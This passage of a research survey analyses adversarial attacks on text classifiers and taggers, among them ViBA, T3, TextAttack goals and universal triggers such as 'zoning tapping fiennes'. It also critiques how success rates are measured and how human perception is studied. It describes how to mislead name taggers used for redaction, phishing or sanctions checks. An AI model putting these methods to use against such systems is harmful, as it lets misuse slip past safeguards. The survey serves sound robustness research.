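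In *Adversarial Named-Entity Recognition with Word Attributions and Disentanglement*, Jin, Vinzamuri and colleagues combine edits to names and context in one attack. They replace names with others from the same Wikidata category and use GPT-2 to suggest new context words. With up to three changed words, the attack succeeded on 54% of CoNLL-2003 sentences, compared with the 44% that Simoncini and Spanakis had reported for BERT-Attack. This is weak evidence that the new method is better, because BERT-Attack could not edit names in that test, and the comparison leaves out the version of DeepWordBug that could, which reached 78%.

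Their study provides some further evidence that names are a good place to edit. They ranked words by gradient, and the top-ranked words were context words 98.9% of the time, although context words make up only 83.2% of the text. After they adjusted the method to select more names, the success rate with one changed word rose from 25% to 36%.

### Inserting part of a name somewhere else

Yang and colleagues tried to limit label shift by inserting only one word. Their attack, ViBA (Virtual Boundary Attack), copies the first or last word of a name to another place in the sentence. In "His name is Paul Fischer", the tagger correctly found a person. In "Fischer his name is Paul Fischer", it no longer recognised "Paul Fischer", although the correct tags for those two words had not changed.

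The attack works because taggers rely heavily on the first and last words of a name. On English OntoNotes text, hiding either one lowered the probability a RoBERTa tagger gave the correct entity type by 48 percentage points on average, compared with 26 points for hiding a middle word.

ViBA never inserts a word inside a name or within two words of one, because the insertion could form a new name with its neighbours. An attack succeeds if it meets either of two conditions:

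- the tags change somewhere other than around the inserted word
- the inserted word's tag changes when the original name is hidden

The paper illustrates the hidden-name condition with "South it works with South Korea". The tagger labelled the first "South" as a place, but not when masks replaced "South Korea".

The abstract gives a success rate of 70% to 90%, but the full results range from 56% to 73% on English and 86% to 93% on Chinese, with the lowest rates on W-NUT 2017. Yang and colleagues suggest that the Chinese rates are higher because the sentences are longer and contain more names, which gives the attack more options. Increasing the minimum distance from one word to four reduced the success rate on English OntoNotes from 74.6% to 55.6%. The researchers found slight label shift at a distance of one word, but the four-word minimum also leaves fewer places to insert the word.

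Neither condition uses the gold tags. One compares the tags elsewhere in the sentence with the tagger's earlier output, so an attack that corrected a tagging mistake would count as a success. The hidden-name condition detects an unstable prediction, not necessarily a wrong one, and it is unclear what the correct tag for a stray "South" would be. This condition strongly affects the results, since 51% to 55% of names in English OntoNotes met it, while only 15% to 22% caused a change elsewhere in the sentence.

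The hidden-name condition also affects the comparison with other attacks, because it gave ViBA a second way to succeed. CLARE and RockNER's context edits could succeed only by changing the predicted tags. On the same data, ViBA succeeded on 70.0% of sentences, CLARE on 55.0% and RockNER's context edits on 17.1%.

### Training on adversarial sentences

The choice of rule also affects how well a defence appears to work. Simoncini and Spanakis trained a BERT tagger on a third of the CoNLL-2003 training data, attacked it on those sentences, and retrained it with some of the successful attacks added. They then ran DeepWordBug against it, with permission to edit names:

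| Added adversarial sentences | F1 under attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 89% |
| 500 | 72% | 84% |
| 2,000 | 79% | 82% |

F1 on attacked text rose by 28 percentage points, while the attack's success rate fell by only seven. The attack still caused at least one error in most sentences, but fewer names were mistagged. This is a large improvement for a company that counts mentions of its products, but a small one for a hospital that must remove every patient's name. F1 on unedited text stayed at about 90%. Training against BERT-Attack with 1,000 added sentences reduced that attack's success rate from 20% to 12%, also without harming performance on unedited text.

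Other results are mixed. Lin and colleagues replaced the letters of names in the training data with random ones, which only raised F1 on swapped names from 63.4% to 66.3%. Yang and colleagues, in a 2023 preprint of the ViBA paper, added ViBA's sentences to the training data. On Chinese, the attack's success rate fell from 85.5% to 77.7% with little loss of F1 on ordinary text. On English, it fell from 73.2% to 68.6%, but F1 dropped from 89.2% to 75.4%. One possible reason is that the training data tagged every inserted word as O. Training on sentences where "Fischer" is tagged O may make a tagger less likely to recognise Fischer as a name.

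### Results from 2025

In *Resilience of Named Entity Recognition models against adversarial attacks*, Walkowiak (2025) repeated Dirkson and colleagues' name attack on two Polish taggers. WiNER is a fine-tuned RoBERTa model, and Liner2 is an older statistical tagger that uses hand-designed features such as spelling patterns and dictionary information.

| Dataset | Tagger | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
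| KPWr, mixed texts | Liner2 | 86% | 76% |
| KPWr, mixed texts | WiNER | 89% | 71% |
| CEN, economic texts | Liner2 | 88% | 76% |
| CEN, economic texts | WiNER | 92% | 75% |

These results confirm that replacing a name with another of the same type can mislead a fine-tuned tagger. The damage looks much smaller than the 97.5% success rate on CoNLL-2003, but Walkowiak allowed at most five replacements per name instead of 50 and included words outside names when calculating F1.

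Better performance on ordinary text is not a reliable sign that a tagger is robust. Lin and colleagues had earlier found that such taggers also tended to hold up better under attack, but in Walkowiak's tests the better tagger lost more under attack and finished slightly behind on both datasets.

Walkowiak reports missed names, partly missed names and wrong types separately. WiNER's rates of missed and partly missed names rose sharply, whereas most of the errors in Dirkson and colleagues' name attack on CoNLL-2003 were wrong types. The distinction matters when removing names from confidential documents, one of the uses Walkowiak discusses, because a missed name stays in the text, while a person's name labelled as an organisation may still be removed.

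*FLUKE* (2025) tested taggers on Wikipedia sentences and found that all except BERT relied heavily on capital letters. Das and Paik had also found this reliance in 2022. All the models also recognised names from some regions better than names from others, so the effect of replacing a name may depend on where the new one comes from.

Unnatural test sentences remain a problem, and ViBA's "Fischer his name is Paul Fischer" is a clear example. In *Towards Robust Universal Information Extraction*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2025) criticise existing robustness datasets for using small models or handwritten rules that often produce such sentences.

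A specific application can make the scoring rule easier to choose. *PiMRef* (2025) describes a phishing detector that uses a tagger to find the sender's claimed identity and the action the email requests. Its tests include inserting a word before the claimed identity and misspelling the identity. They measure whether the tagger still finds and correctly classifies the phrases the detector uses.

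## Targeted success and what it is compared with

A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong answer, such as "Real Madrid" tagged as a place or an angry post labelled as joyful. With two labels, any wrong answer is the wanted one, but with three or more labels, or with entity tags, the targeted and untargeted success rates can differ greatly. A targeted rate also needs a baseline, because the model gives some texts the wanted answer even before the attack.

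### How far apart the two rates can be

Suppose a classifier has K labels and gets N texts right. An exhaustive search tries every edit within the perturbation budget, so it finds every label the attacker could reach. Let rᵢ be the number of wrong labels that the attacker can reach from text i, which lies between 0 and K − 1. If researchers try each wrong label as a target, the attack succeeds on rᵢ of the K − 1 targets for that text. An untargeted attack succeeds if rᵢ is at least 1. The averages over all texts are:

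- mean targeted rate: T = (1/N) × Σᵢ rᵢ / (K − 1)
- untargeted rate: U = (1/N) × the number of texts with rᵢ ≥ 1

A text with no reachable label adds nothing to either sum. A text with at least one adds exactly 1 to the untargeted sum and between 1/(K − 1) and 1 to the targeted sum. The untargeted rate is therefore at least as high as the targeted rate, and at most K − 1 times as high:

T ≤ U ≤ (K − 1)T

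U also cannot exceed 100%. With two labels, K − 1 is 1 and the two rates are equal.

With six emotions, T can be anywhere from a fifth of U to equal to U. Suppose an attack can change the labels of 60 out of 100 texts, so U is 60%. If it can move each of the 60 to any of the five wrong emotions, T is also 60%. If it can move each to only one wrong emotion, it succeeds on 60 of the 500 pairs of text and target, so T is 12%. The average number of wrong labels within reach of a vulnerable text is (K − 1)T / U, which is five in the first case and one in the second, a difference that can't be seen from U alone.

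Real searches are not exhaustive, so the measured U can be lower than T. An untargeted search may fail on a text that a search for one particular label would have flipped. Researchers can avoid this by running a search for every wrong label and counting an untargeted success if any of them works. This takes K − 1 searches per text. The encoding attack's search uses 352 queries, so with six emotions the five searches would require 1,760 queries per text.

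### The experiments on emotions, names and entailment

Boucher and colleagues ran targeted attacks on three tasks. In each, they targeted every possible label or entity type, including any the model had already returned. The table gives the success rate for the most effective class of encoding edit with a budget of five. The number of attempts is for one class of edit at one budget.

| Task | Victim model | Texts | Targets per text | Attempts | Success rate |
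|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | RoBERTa | 100 | 3 | 300 | 80.0% |
| NER | BERT | 500 | 4 | 2,000 | 90.2% |
| Emotion | DistilBERT | 500 | 6 | 3,000 | 79.2% |

The NER test used the first 500 texts in the CoNLL-2003 test set, and the emotion test used the first 500 in the Emotion dataset's test set. The entailment test used fewer texts because each one needed several searches. Boucher and colleagues expect a longer search to find more successful edits, so they treat their results as a lower bound.

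These rates include successes that required no attack. A classifier always returns exactly one label, so if an experiment tries all K labels as targets, one of them already matches the model's output on the unedited text. If success only requires the output to match the target, the success rate before any edits is therefore 1/K. This zero-budget baseline is 33.3% for entailment and 16.7% for emotion.

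Boucher and colleagues put the entailment baseline at about 33%, reasoning that one of the three labels is correct. But the baseline doesn't depend on the classifier's accuracy, because a classifier that got every text wrong would still return one of the three labels each time and score 33.3%.

To find how often the attack reached a new label, let R be the reported rate and s the share of already satisfied targets that are still satisfied after the attack. Then:

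R = [s + (K − 1)T] / K, so T = (KR − s) / (K − 1)

T now covers every label other than the original prediction, whether or not that prediction was correct. If every satisfied target stays satisfied, s is 1. For emotion, this gives (6 × 79.2% − 100%) / 5, or about 75.0%. Boucher and colleagues did not publish this corrected figure or the others in the next table, which are calculated from their results.

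| Task | Reported rate | Zero-budget baseline | Rate for new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, attacker has the scores | 80.0% | 33.3% | 70.0% |
| Entailment, attacker has only the label | 79.6% | 33.3% | 69.4% |
| Emotion | 79.2% | 16.7% | 75.0% |

It is reasonable to assume that s is 1. The budget is a maximum, so an attacker who already has the wanted label can leave the text alone, and a search that favours edits raising that label's probability would rarely choose one that loses the label. If some satisfied targets were lost, the attack must have succeeded more often on the others. The emotion figure of 75.0% is therefore the lowest value consistent with the reported rate, and it would rise to 77.0% if s were 90%.

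The correction reverses the order of the two classifiers. Entailment looks slightly easier to attack in the reported figures, but emotion has the higher rate for new labels. The difference is only five points and the entailment test used 100 texts, so this is weak evidence that the emotion model was more vulnerable. The reversal does show that targeted rates for different numbers of labels are not comparable until the baseline is removed.

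Because U is never below T, an attacker could move at least 75% of the messages to some other emotion. The upper limit, five times 75%, is above 100%, so it adds no information. Success rates may also differ widely between targets. The average would still be 75% if the attack always reached three of the wrong emotions and reached the other two only 37.5% of the time.

On entailment, an attacker without the scores lost only 0.4 points, or about one attempt in 300. The disadvantage was larger with smaller budgets, but still slight. Boucher and colleagues did not report a label-only test on emotions or names. Scores may matter more for emotions, because four of the five wrong labels are misses.

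Invisible characters provide a check on the baseline. The tokenizer deletes them before they reach the NER and emotion models, so their success rate should stay at the baseline at every budget.

### When a tagger has reached the target

For NER, the four targets were the entity types person, location, organisation and miscellaneous. Boucher and colleagues counted an attack as successful if at least one token in the output had the target type. They chose this criterion because encoding edits usually disrupt the tokenizer and so change the number of tokens. If an edit splits "Madrid" from one token into three, the old and new tags no longer line up and cannot simply be compared by position.

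Under this rule, a sentence that already contains a person satisfies the target "person" with no edits. The baseline is therefore the average share of the four types that the tagger already finds in a sentence:

B = (average number of different types found per sentence) / 4

Unlike the baseline for a classifier, B depends on the data. The flat line for invisible characters would show its value, and the vertical scale of that graph in Boucher's thesis starts at 30%. If B were 30%, the tagger would find 1.2 different types in an average sentence, which is plausible for news stories. But the start of the scale is only a rough guide, since the lowest number on the emotion graph's scale is 20% and the baseline there must be 16.7%.

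If satisfied targets stay satisfied, the success rate on the remaining targets is:

(R − B) / (1 − B)

With R at 90.2%, the attack reached 87.8% of the targets that weren't already satisfied if the baseline is 20%, 86.0% if it is 30% and 83.7% if it is 40%. The exact baseline therefore makes little difference when R is this high, but it would matter much more at a low success rate. If R were 50% and the baseline 30%, the attack would have reached only 28.6% of those targets.

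The loose rule is a bigger problem than the baseline. Any token tagged with the target type can satisfy it, even one unrelated to the name the attacker cares about. A strict rule would require a chosen name to get the target type while every other tag stays the same. In the invented sentence "Maria Silva joined Real Madrid in June", suppose the attacker wants "Real Madrid" to be tagged as a location. The table shows which of several possible outputs would count as successes under each rule. Words not mentioned keep their correct tags.

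| Tagger's output | Loose rule, target "location" | Strict rule, "Real Madrid" as location |
|---|---|---|
| All tags correct | no | no |
| "Real Madrid" is a location | yes | yes |
| "Madrid" is a location, "Real" is O | yes | no |
| "June" is a location | yes | no |
| "Real Madrid" is a location, "Maria Silva" is O | yes | no |

Four of the five outputs satisfy the loose rule and only one satisfies the strict rule. The unedited sentence already satisfies the loose rule when the target is "person" or "organisation", so that rule's baseline for this sentence is 50%. The strict rule's baseline is zero as long as the tagger labelled the unedited sentence correctly.

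The strict rule may require more than an attacker needs. Someone who wants the tagger to label a club as a city may not care whether it also misses "Maria Silva". A reasonable compromise is to require the chosen type on the chosen name and report separately how many other tags changed. This would distinguish an attack that controls the output from one that only scrambles it.

A stricter test is possible even when the attack changes the number of tokens. The researcher knows which characters the attack inserted, replaced or moved, and so can trace each new token back to the part of the original sentence it came from. A name would count as a location if all the tokens from its characters had that type. Reordering complicates this, because a swap can move a letter across a word boundary, but a rule for such cases is not hard to write.

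Boucher and colleagues published all their adversarial examples, so others could apply a strict rule to the NER results without repeating the search. The resulting rate would be a lower bound, because the search was not designed to satisfy that rule and may have missed edits that did. The 90.2% success rate shows that five invisible or nearly invisible edits can usually make a chosen type appear somewhere in a sentence, but not how often an attacker can give a particular name a particular type.

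The experiment's four targets also did not include O, the tag that matters most to an attacker who wants a sanctions check to miss a listed name. Changing the name's tag from person to organisation might also work if the system only checks people. Otherwise, the relevant figure is how often a chosen name is tagged O, which the loose rule cannot measure.

### Four goals in TextAttack

Software can build a baseline into its results without the user noticing. The toolkit TextAttack offers several goals for targeted attacks that differ in what they count.

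TextAttack's *Goal Functions API Reference* describes an attack with the standard targeted goal for classifiers as complete when the model predicts the target label. In TextAttack's code, the attack is also complete if the target is the correct label, whatever the model predicts. Suppose a message expresses joy, the classifier labels it as sadness, and the attacker's target is joy. The code reports a success even if the model still predicts sadness.

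This condition makes sense if the software leaves such texts out of the test, because moving a text to its correct label would not cause an error. TextAttack's goal functions normally skip inputs that already meet the goal. However, TextAttack's version of the attack from *Bad Characters* turns skipping off by default, so the search also runs on those inputs and they can count as successes.

The effect on the baseline is easy to calculate. Let a be the classifier's accuracy, and suppose an experiment tries all K labels as targets. A correctly labelled text satisfies one target before any edit. A wrongly labelled text satisfies two, its predicted label and its correct label. The baseline is therefore:

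(2 − a) / K

With six labels, this is 18.3% instead of 16.7% at 90% accuracy, and 23.3% at 60% accuracy. The less accurate the classifier, the more successes the rule counts that the attack did not cause.

TextAttack's strict goal drops the second condition, so an attack succeeds only if the prediction matches the target label. The baseline for this goal is 1/K if skipping is off and every label is used as a target. To count only changed predictions, a user still has to exclude texts that the classifier gave the target label before the attack.

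A third goal changes how the search ranks candidates. The standard and strict goals score a candidate by the target's probability, which can be misleading with three or more labels. Suppose the target is joy and the search has two candidates:

| Candidate | Joy | Sadness | Anger | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | sadness |
| B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | joy |

Candidate B achieves the goal, but candidate A has the higher score, so a search that keeps only the highest-scoring candidate could discard a successful edit. The third goal adds 1 to the score whenever the target is the predicted label. Candidate B then scores 1.40, and no unsuccessful candidate can score higher. This problem can't occur with two labels, because the target is then the predicted label exactly when its probability is above one half.

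The NER goal has a more serious discrepancy between its description and its code. According to the description, the goal is to suppress a given entity type by reducing the tagger's total confidence in it. TextAttack's code instead adds up the tagger's confidence over all tokens labelled with that type and reports success as soon as the total is above zero. This is the loose rule from *Bad Characters*, which only requires the type to appear somewhere. A user who relied on the description to hide people's names would therefore get reversed results. A sentence in which the tagger detected a person would count as a success before any edit, and a sentence in which the attack had suppressed every person tag would count as a failure.

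Adding up the confidences can also favour several uncertain tags over one confident tag. Three tokens tagged as locations with a confidence of 0.5 each score 1.5, while a single name tagged as a location with a confidence of 0.99 scores only 0.99. An attacker who wants to change how one name is tagged would need a score based only on that name's tokens.

### Pushing a review to the opposite rating

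Star ratings make it easy to see the difference between causing any error and causing a chosen one, since mistaking one star for two is a much smaller error than mistaking it for five. In *T3*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2019) attacked classifiers that predict the one-to-five star rating of a Yelp review. They tried to make the classifiers predict five stars for reviews with fewer than three stars, and one star for reviews with more than three.

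T3 leaves the review as it is and puts one new sentence in front of it. It relies on an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which the first turns a sentence into vectors and the second rebuilds the sentence from them. Both follow the sentence's grammatical tree, which records which word depends on which. The attack works as follows:

1. Pick a sentence from the review and turn it into a vector z.
2. Use the classifier's gradients to find a small change z* that moves the prediction towards the target.
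3. Turn z + z* back into a sentence and add it to the front of the review.

The second step minimises the following quantity, where ‖z*‖ is the size of the change and c sets the balance between a small change and a successful attack:

‖z*‖ + c × max(ℓ − Z_t, −κ)

Z_t is the target's logit when the classifier reads the new sentence followed by the review, and ℓ is the largest logit among the other labels. While Z_t is below ℓ, the difference ℓ − Z_t is positive and the attack keeps trying to reduce it. Once Z_t exceeds ℓ by κ, increasing the gap further does not improve the score. Because the score compares the target with the other label that has the largest logit, it avoids the problem with candidates A and B above.

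Suppose a model gives a one-star review logits of 3.0, 2.6, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.0 for one to five stars. An untargeted attack only has to close the gap of 0.4 between one and two stars. T3 has to close the gap of 4.0 between one and five stars, and the five-star logit must also end up above the other three.

In one of the paper's examples, the attack took the sentence "I kept expecting to see donkeys and chickens walking around," replaced "donkeys" with "chickens," and put the result in front of the review. The prediction changed from the most negative rating to the most positive, although the review still ended by calling the place awful.

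The table shows the results for a BERT classifier. Seq2Sick is an older gradient attack designed for models that generate text. Wang and colleagues adapted it to classification. All the attacks could edit only the added sentence.

| Attack | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|
| T3, with BERT's weights | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| Seq2Sick, with BERT's weights | 97.4% | 98.8% |
| T3, prepared on another model | 49.9% | 68.6% |
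| Seq2Sick, prepared on another model | 21.8% | 51.0% |
| TextFooler, black-box | 4.2% | 31.8% |

When the attacker had access to the model's weights, forcing the opposite rating succeeded almost as often as causing any error. T3 shows that targeted attacks on sentiment models can work nearly every time, at least against a 2019 classifier with no defence. The gap between the targeted and untargeted success rates widened when the attacker had to prepare the sentence on another model and could not adjust it to the victim model.

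The untargeted success rates may also have a large baseline. Wang and colleagues count an untargeted success whenever the output differs from the correct rating, and BERT's accuracy on unedited reviews was only 70.3%. If the test included the reviews that BERT already got wrong, an attack that did nothing would score 29.7%, only 2.1 points below TextFooler's 31.8%. This would not make TextFooler a weak attack in general, since it normally edits the review itself.

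The same assumption would also affect the interpretation of the T3 row for sentences prepared on another model. If all of BERT's original errors remained errors, T3 caused new errors in (68.6 − 29.7) / 70.3, or about 55%, of the reviews that BERT had rated correctly. Much of the 19-point gap between the targeted and untargeted rates would then come from BERT's original errors.

The targeted column probably has a much lower baseline. TextFooler's rate of 4.2% suggests that BERT rarely gave a review the opposite extreme rating by itself. The baseline depends on the choice of targets. *Bad Characters* raises it by including the current answer among its targets, while T3 keeps it low by picking a distant target. The upper limit of (K − 1)T does not apply to T3, because T3 used only one target for each review instead of all four wrong ratings.

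A second version of T3 changes one vector for the whole sentence instead of the vectors for its words. People preferred its text in 66% of comparisons, but it left BERT with an accuracy of 36.3%, compared with 0.7% for the word version. For both versions, the share of reviews that people classified correctly fell from 95% to 82%. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the human errors to noise in how they combined people's answers, and suggest that the extra length may also have contributed. Some of the added sentences may also have changed the impression the review gave, in which case part of the attack's success is label shift.

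### One trigger for every text

T3 generates a new sentence for each review. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) instead searches for a single short sequence that pushes any text towards one label. An attacker can prepare such a trigger once and share it with others, who can use it without access to the victim model.

The search looks for the trigger a that gives the lowest average of L(t, f(a followed by x)) over many texts x, where t is the target, f the model and L the loss. For a sentiment classifier, it starts with "the the the" in front of every text in a batch. It computes the average gradient at each of the three positions and uses it, much as HotFlip does, to estimate which words would reduce the loss most. It tests 20 candidates for each position, keeps the best, and repeats this on further batches. Wallace and colleagues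 excluded words that express sentiment, because putting "amazing" in front of a negative review would be a trivial solution.

In tests on an LSTM trained on SST-2, putting the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive texts reduced accuracy from 86.2% to 29.1%. Putting "comedy comedy blutarsky" in front of negative texts reduced it from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers worked better, with accuracy on positive texts falling to 46% with one word and 13% with ten.

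With only two labels, every text not labelled positive is labelled negative, so the first trigger's targeted success rate was 70.9%. The baseline, from the model's original errors, was 13.8%. If those errors all remained, the first trigger flipped about 66% of the texts the model had labelled correctly, and the second flipped about 73%.

The two triggers provide some evidence that the effect depends on which words the search finds, and that not just any odd words at the start of a text would produce it. If strange words simply pushed the model towards "negative", a different set of them would not push it so strongly towards "positive". Prepending random words would be a more direct test.

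The entailment results from Wallace and colleagues are a better example of targeted reporting, because the task has three labels and the unedited results appear alongside the edited ones. Wallace and colleagues added one word to the start of the second sentence in each pair. The table shows one model's predictions for pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first.

| Added word | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
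|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 8.6% | 2.0% |
| nobody | 0.2% | 0.4% | 99.4% |
| never | 1.1% | 3.0% | 95.9% |
| sad | 0.5% | 94.2% | 5.3% |
| championship | 0.1% | 98.4% | 1.5% |

Adding "nobody" or "sad" reduced accuracy to 0.5% or less, but "nobody" made almost every answer a contradiction, while "sad" made almost every answer neutral. Neither effect appears in the row with no added word. Accuracy alone would hide this difference, which is the most interesting one in the table. T and U are also nearly equal here, because the attacker could move almost every one of these pairs to either wrong label.

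Predictions were much harder to change for pairs whose correct label was contradiction. The most damaging word listed, "impress", raised the share of neutral answers from 10.1% to 36.0% but lowered the share of entailment answers from 5.1% to 0.2%, so it would have been useless to an attacker who wanted entailment. A single average over all starting labels and targets would hide this, but a table of predicted labels for each starting label, before and after the attack, would show it.

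Wallace and colleagues trace the triggers to patterns in the training data. For example, "nobody" is among the words most strongly associated with contradiction in the dataset, and the model seems to have learned to treat the word itself as a sign of contradiction. Some of these successes may also involve label shift. A reader might take "nobody" in front of "a man is outside" as a clumsy denial, which would make "contradiction" a defensible answer. Label shift is a much less convincing explanation for "championship".

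For question answering, where the trigger contained the target answer, the same study used the target answer alone as another kind of baseline. On "when" questions, the full trigger made one model answer "january 2014" 39.4% of the time, compared with 28.6% when only that date was added. On "why" questions, the full trigger succeeded 31.6% of the time and the target answer alone 0.6%. The surrounding words therefore accounted for nearly all of the success on "why" questions but a much smaller part on "when" questions. For sentiment, a comparable test would replace the trigger with neutral words of the same length.

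A universal trigger, which has to work on any input, is weaker than an attack written for one input, at least when the target is very specific. In Wang and colleagues' tests on question answering, universal triggers made a BERT model give the exact target answer 1.4% of the time, compared with 43.4% for the word version of T3. A sentiment label is a much easier target than an exact phrase, which probably explains why short triggers work so well in sentiment analysis.

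Triggers such as "zoning tapping fiennes" are also easy to spot. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) uses part-of-speech tagging and perplexity to try to find natural-sounding replacements that still work on any input. It tests them on sentiment analysis and retrains models on them to make the models more robust. Natural wording makes a fair baseline more important, because a fluent phrase is more likely to express an opinion. If the trigger were "a long and joyless evening", a classifier that switched from positive to negative might be correct. Researchers would need to check that people still give the combined text its original label, and that a neutral phrase of similar length does not have the same effect.

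## What readers notice and whether the meaning survives

Success rates show how often an edit changes a model's answer, but not how the edited text looks to a person. Researchers often call an edit "imperceptible", which can mean any of three things:

- a reader who sees the original and edited texts side by side can't tell them apart
- the edited text doesn't look tampered with on its own
- a reader would still give the edited text the same label or tags

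Readers rarely see the original text, so it usually doesn't matter to an attacker whether they would notice the edit by comparing the two versions. But the edit must not change the correct label. For several edits to "Real Madrid played beautifully", the table shows what readers would likely notice and whether the meaning would likely survive.

| Edit | Can readers tell the versions apart? | Does it look tampered with? | Same label and tags? |
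|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width space inside "Madrid" | no | no | yes |
| "gorgeously" for "beautifully" | yes | probably not | yes |
| "beautifuly" | yes | looks like a typing error | yes |
| "Řêâl Mâdřîd plâŷêd bêâûtîfûllŷ" | yes | yes | yes |
| "badly" for "beautifully" | yes | no | no |

Readers' suspicion also depends on the setting. Morris and colleagues point out that a sentence that looks normal in a small child's homework may look odd in an academic paper. People who download a pirated PDF may know that someone has altered it and not care.

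### How people judge replaced words

Early papers on word-substitution attacks tested their edits on very few people. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) lists two participants for TextFooler, three for BERT-Attack and 20 for the genetic attack, compared with 378 in its own survey.

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran nine word-substitution attacks on DistilBERT sentiment classifiers for IMDB, MR and Yelp reviews, using texts of up to 50 words. Each participant read five edited texts and five unrelated originals in random order, without knowing which were which. For each text, they chose a sentiment label, rated how clear the meaning was, and decided whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it.

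| | Edited texts | Originals |
|---|---|---|
| Participants gave the correct label | 71.9% | 88.8% |
| Participants judged the text computer-altered | 60.3% | 21.4% |
| Average clarity, from 1 to 4 | 2.60 | 3.44 |

The paper treats the 28.1% of edited texts that participants mislabelled as cases where the edit changed the label. However, participants also mislabelled 11.2% of the originals. If every edit either preserved the sentiment or fully reversed it, and people were equally accurate on both kinds of text, about 22% of the edits reversed it.

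The attacks differed widely. Later in the survey, participants saw some edited texts beside the originals and rated how well each one kept the original meaning, from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes").

| Attack | Correct label | Judged computer-altered | Meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
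| Faster genetic attack | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |

BAE's edits looked less suspicious than TextFooler's, but under the same assumptions as before, about 43% of them reversed the sentiment, compared with 4% of TextFooler's. This fits BAE's use of a masked language model, which can suggest antonyms. In many of BAE's apparent successes, the classifier may therefore have labelled the edited text correctly.

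The 60.3% suspicion rate is probably higher than it would be in ordinary reading. The questionnaire began with an explanation that programs can alter texts by replacing words, so participants were looking for replacements. Dyrmishi and colleagues also sampled evenly across different amounts of editing, up to 40% of the words, and suspicion rose as more words changed. An attack that usually needs few changes would look less suspicious. Even when participants suspected a text, they identified only 45.3% of the changed words. In a separate task where they were told how many words had changed, they found 52.4%.

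Participants were much more suspicious of edited texts whose meaning was unclear. They judged 86.8% of the least clear texts to be computer-altered, but only 25.5% of the clearest.

The paper also reports that participants were less suspicious of texts in which they saw grammar errors, but this finding may come from reading the answers backwards. The question was "Does the text respect grammar rules?", so "yes" means the participant saw no errors. Participants judged 44.6% of the texts to be computer-altered when they answered "yes" and 73.0% when they answered "no". On this reading, bad grammar made people more suspicious, as one would expect.

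A reversal would also explain two other odd results. Participants reported the most errors in CLARE's texts when they saw them alone, but the fewest added errors when they also saw the originals, and BERT-Attack showed the opposite pattern. Reported errors seemed to fall as attacks changed more words, whereas the errors detected by a grammar checker rose.

### Tightening the constraints to match human judgement

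Morris and colleagues had earlier tested TextFooler and the genetic attack with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. For each combination of attack and dataset, they collected ten judgements on each of 100 successful edits.

Workers judged that 57.0% of the MR texts edited by TextFooler and 18.6% of the originals had been altered by a computer. Dyrmishi and colleagues found similar rates, 61.5% and 21.4%, with different participants and a different classifier, which makes both results more credible.

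Other workers saw the two versions side by side and rated, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. The average was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for the genetic attack, both below the 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues wanted. TextFooler had turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The wording of the question can affect the ratings, because people tend to call two sentences "similar" if they share most of their words, even when the meanings differ.

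Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to choose stricter constraints. Workers rated whether one word could replace another without changing a sentence's meaning. Based on these ratings, the researchers raised the minimum word similarity from 0.5 to 0.9. They next generated edits at five sentence-similarity thresholds between 0.95 and 0.99, and chose 0.98, where workers agreed on average that the meaning had survived. They also added a grammar checker. The table shows TextFooler's results against BERT before and after these changes.

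| Dataset | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating after | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The edits also became harder to spot. On MR, workers' accuracy at telling edited texts from originals fell from 69.2% to 58.8%, where guessing would give 50%. The word-similarity threshold limited the attack most. Removing it raised the success rate on MR from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing the sentence threshold raised the rate to 28.7%, and removing the grammar checker raised it to 11.6%.

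Morris and colleagues conclude that models are relatively robust to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. But the success rates under the stricter settings probably understate how often a good edit exists, because fixed thresholds also reject some good edits. In one review, TextFooler changed "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", and BERT's label changed from negative to positive. Most readers would accept this edit, but the attack failed on the same review under those settings.

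Preserving the full meaning is also a stricter requirement than preserving the label. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey, people gave TextFooler's edited texts only a middling score for meaning but labelled them almost as accurately as the originals. TextFooler's success rate would probably fall much less than it did here if readers only had to give the edited text the same sentiment label.

### Edits by people and language models

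Adversarial edits written by people can also change a text's meaning. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, people replaced words to change a sentiment classifier's label, and a separate group judged the results. Only 58% of the human edits that fooled the classifier kept the intended sentiment. One likely reason is that the words with the most influence on a sentiment classifier often express the sentiment, so they are hard to replace without changing it. The human edits were also about as natural and grammatical as machine-made ones.

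Later attacks use language models to find replacements. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models*, introduced LLM-Attack, which ranks words by importance and then asks a model called ChatGLM-Pro for 15 synonyms that fit the sentence. It doesn't replace pronouns or words in names. Two evaluators compared its edits with those of TextFooler and BAE under the same constraints:

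| Texts | Correct label | Judged computer-altered | Success rate on MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 90.2% | not reported | – |
| LLM-Attack | 89.1% | 13.0% | 25.5% |
| TextFooler, same constraints | 78.3% | 56.5% | 31.4% |
| BAE, same constraints | 77.2% | 39.1% | 16.2% |

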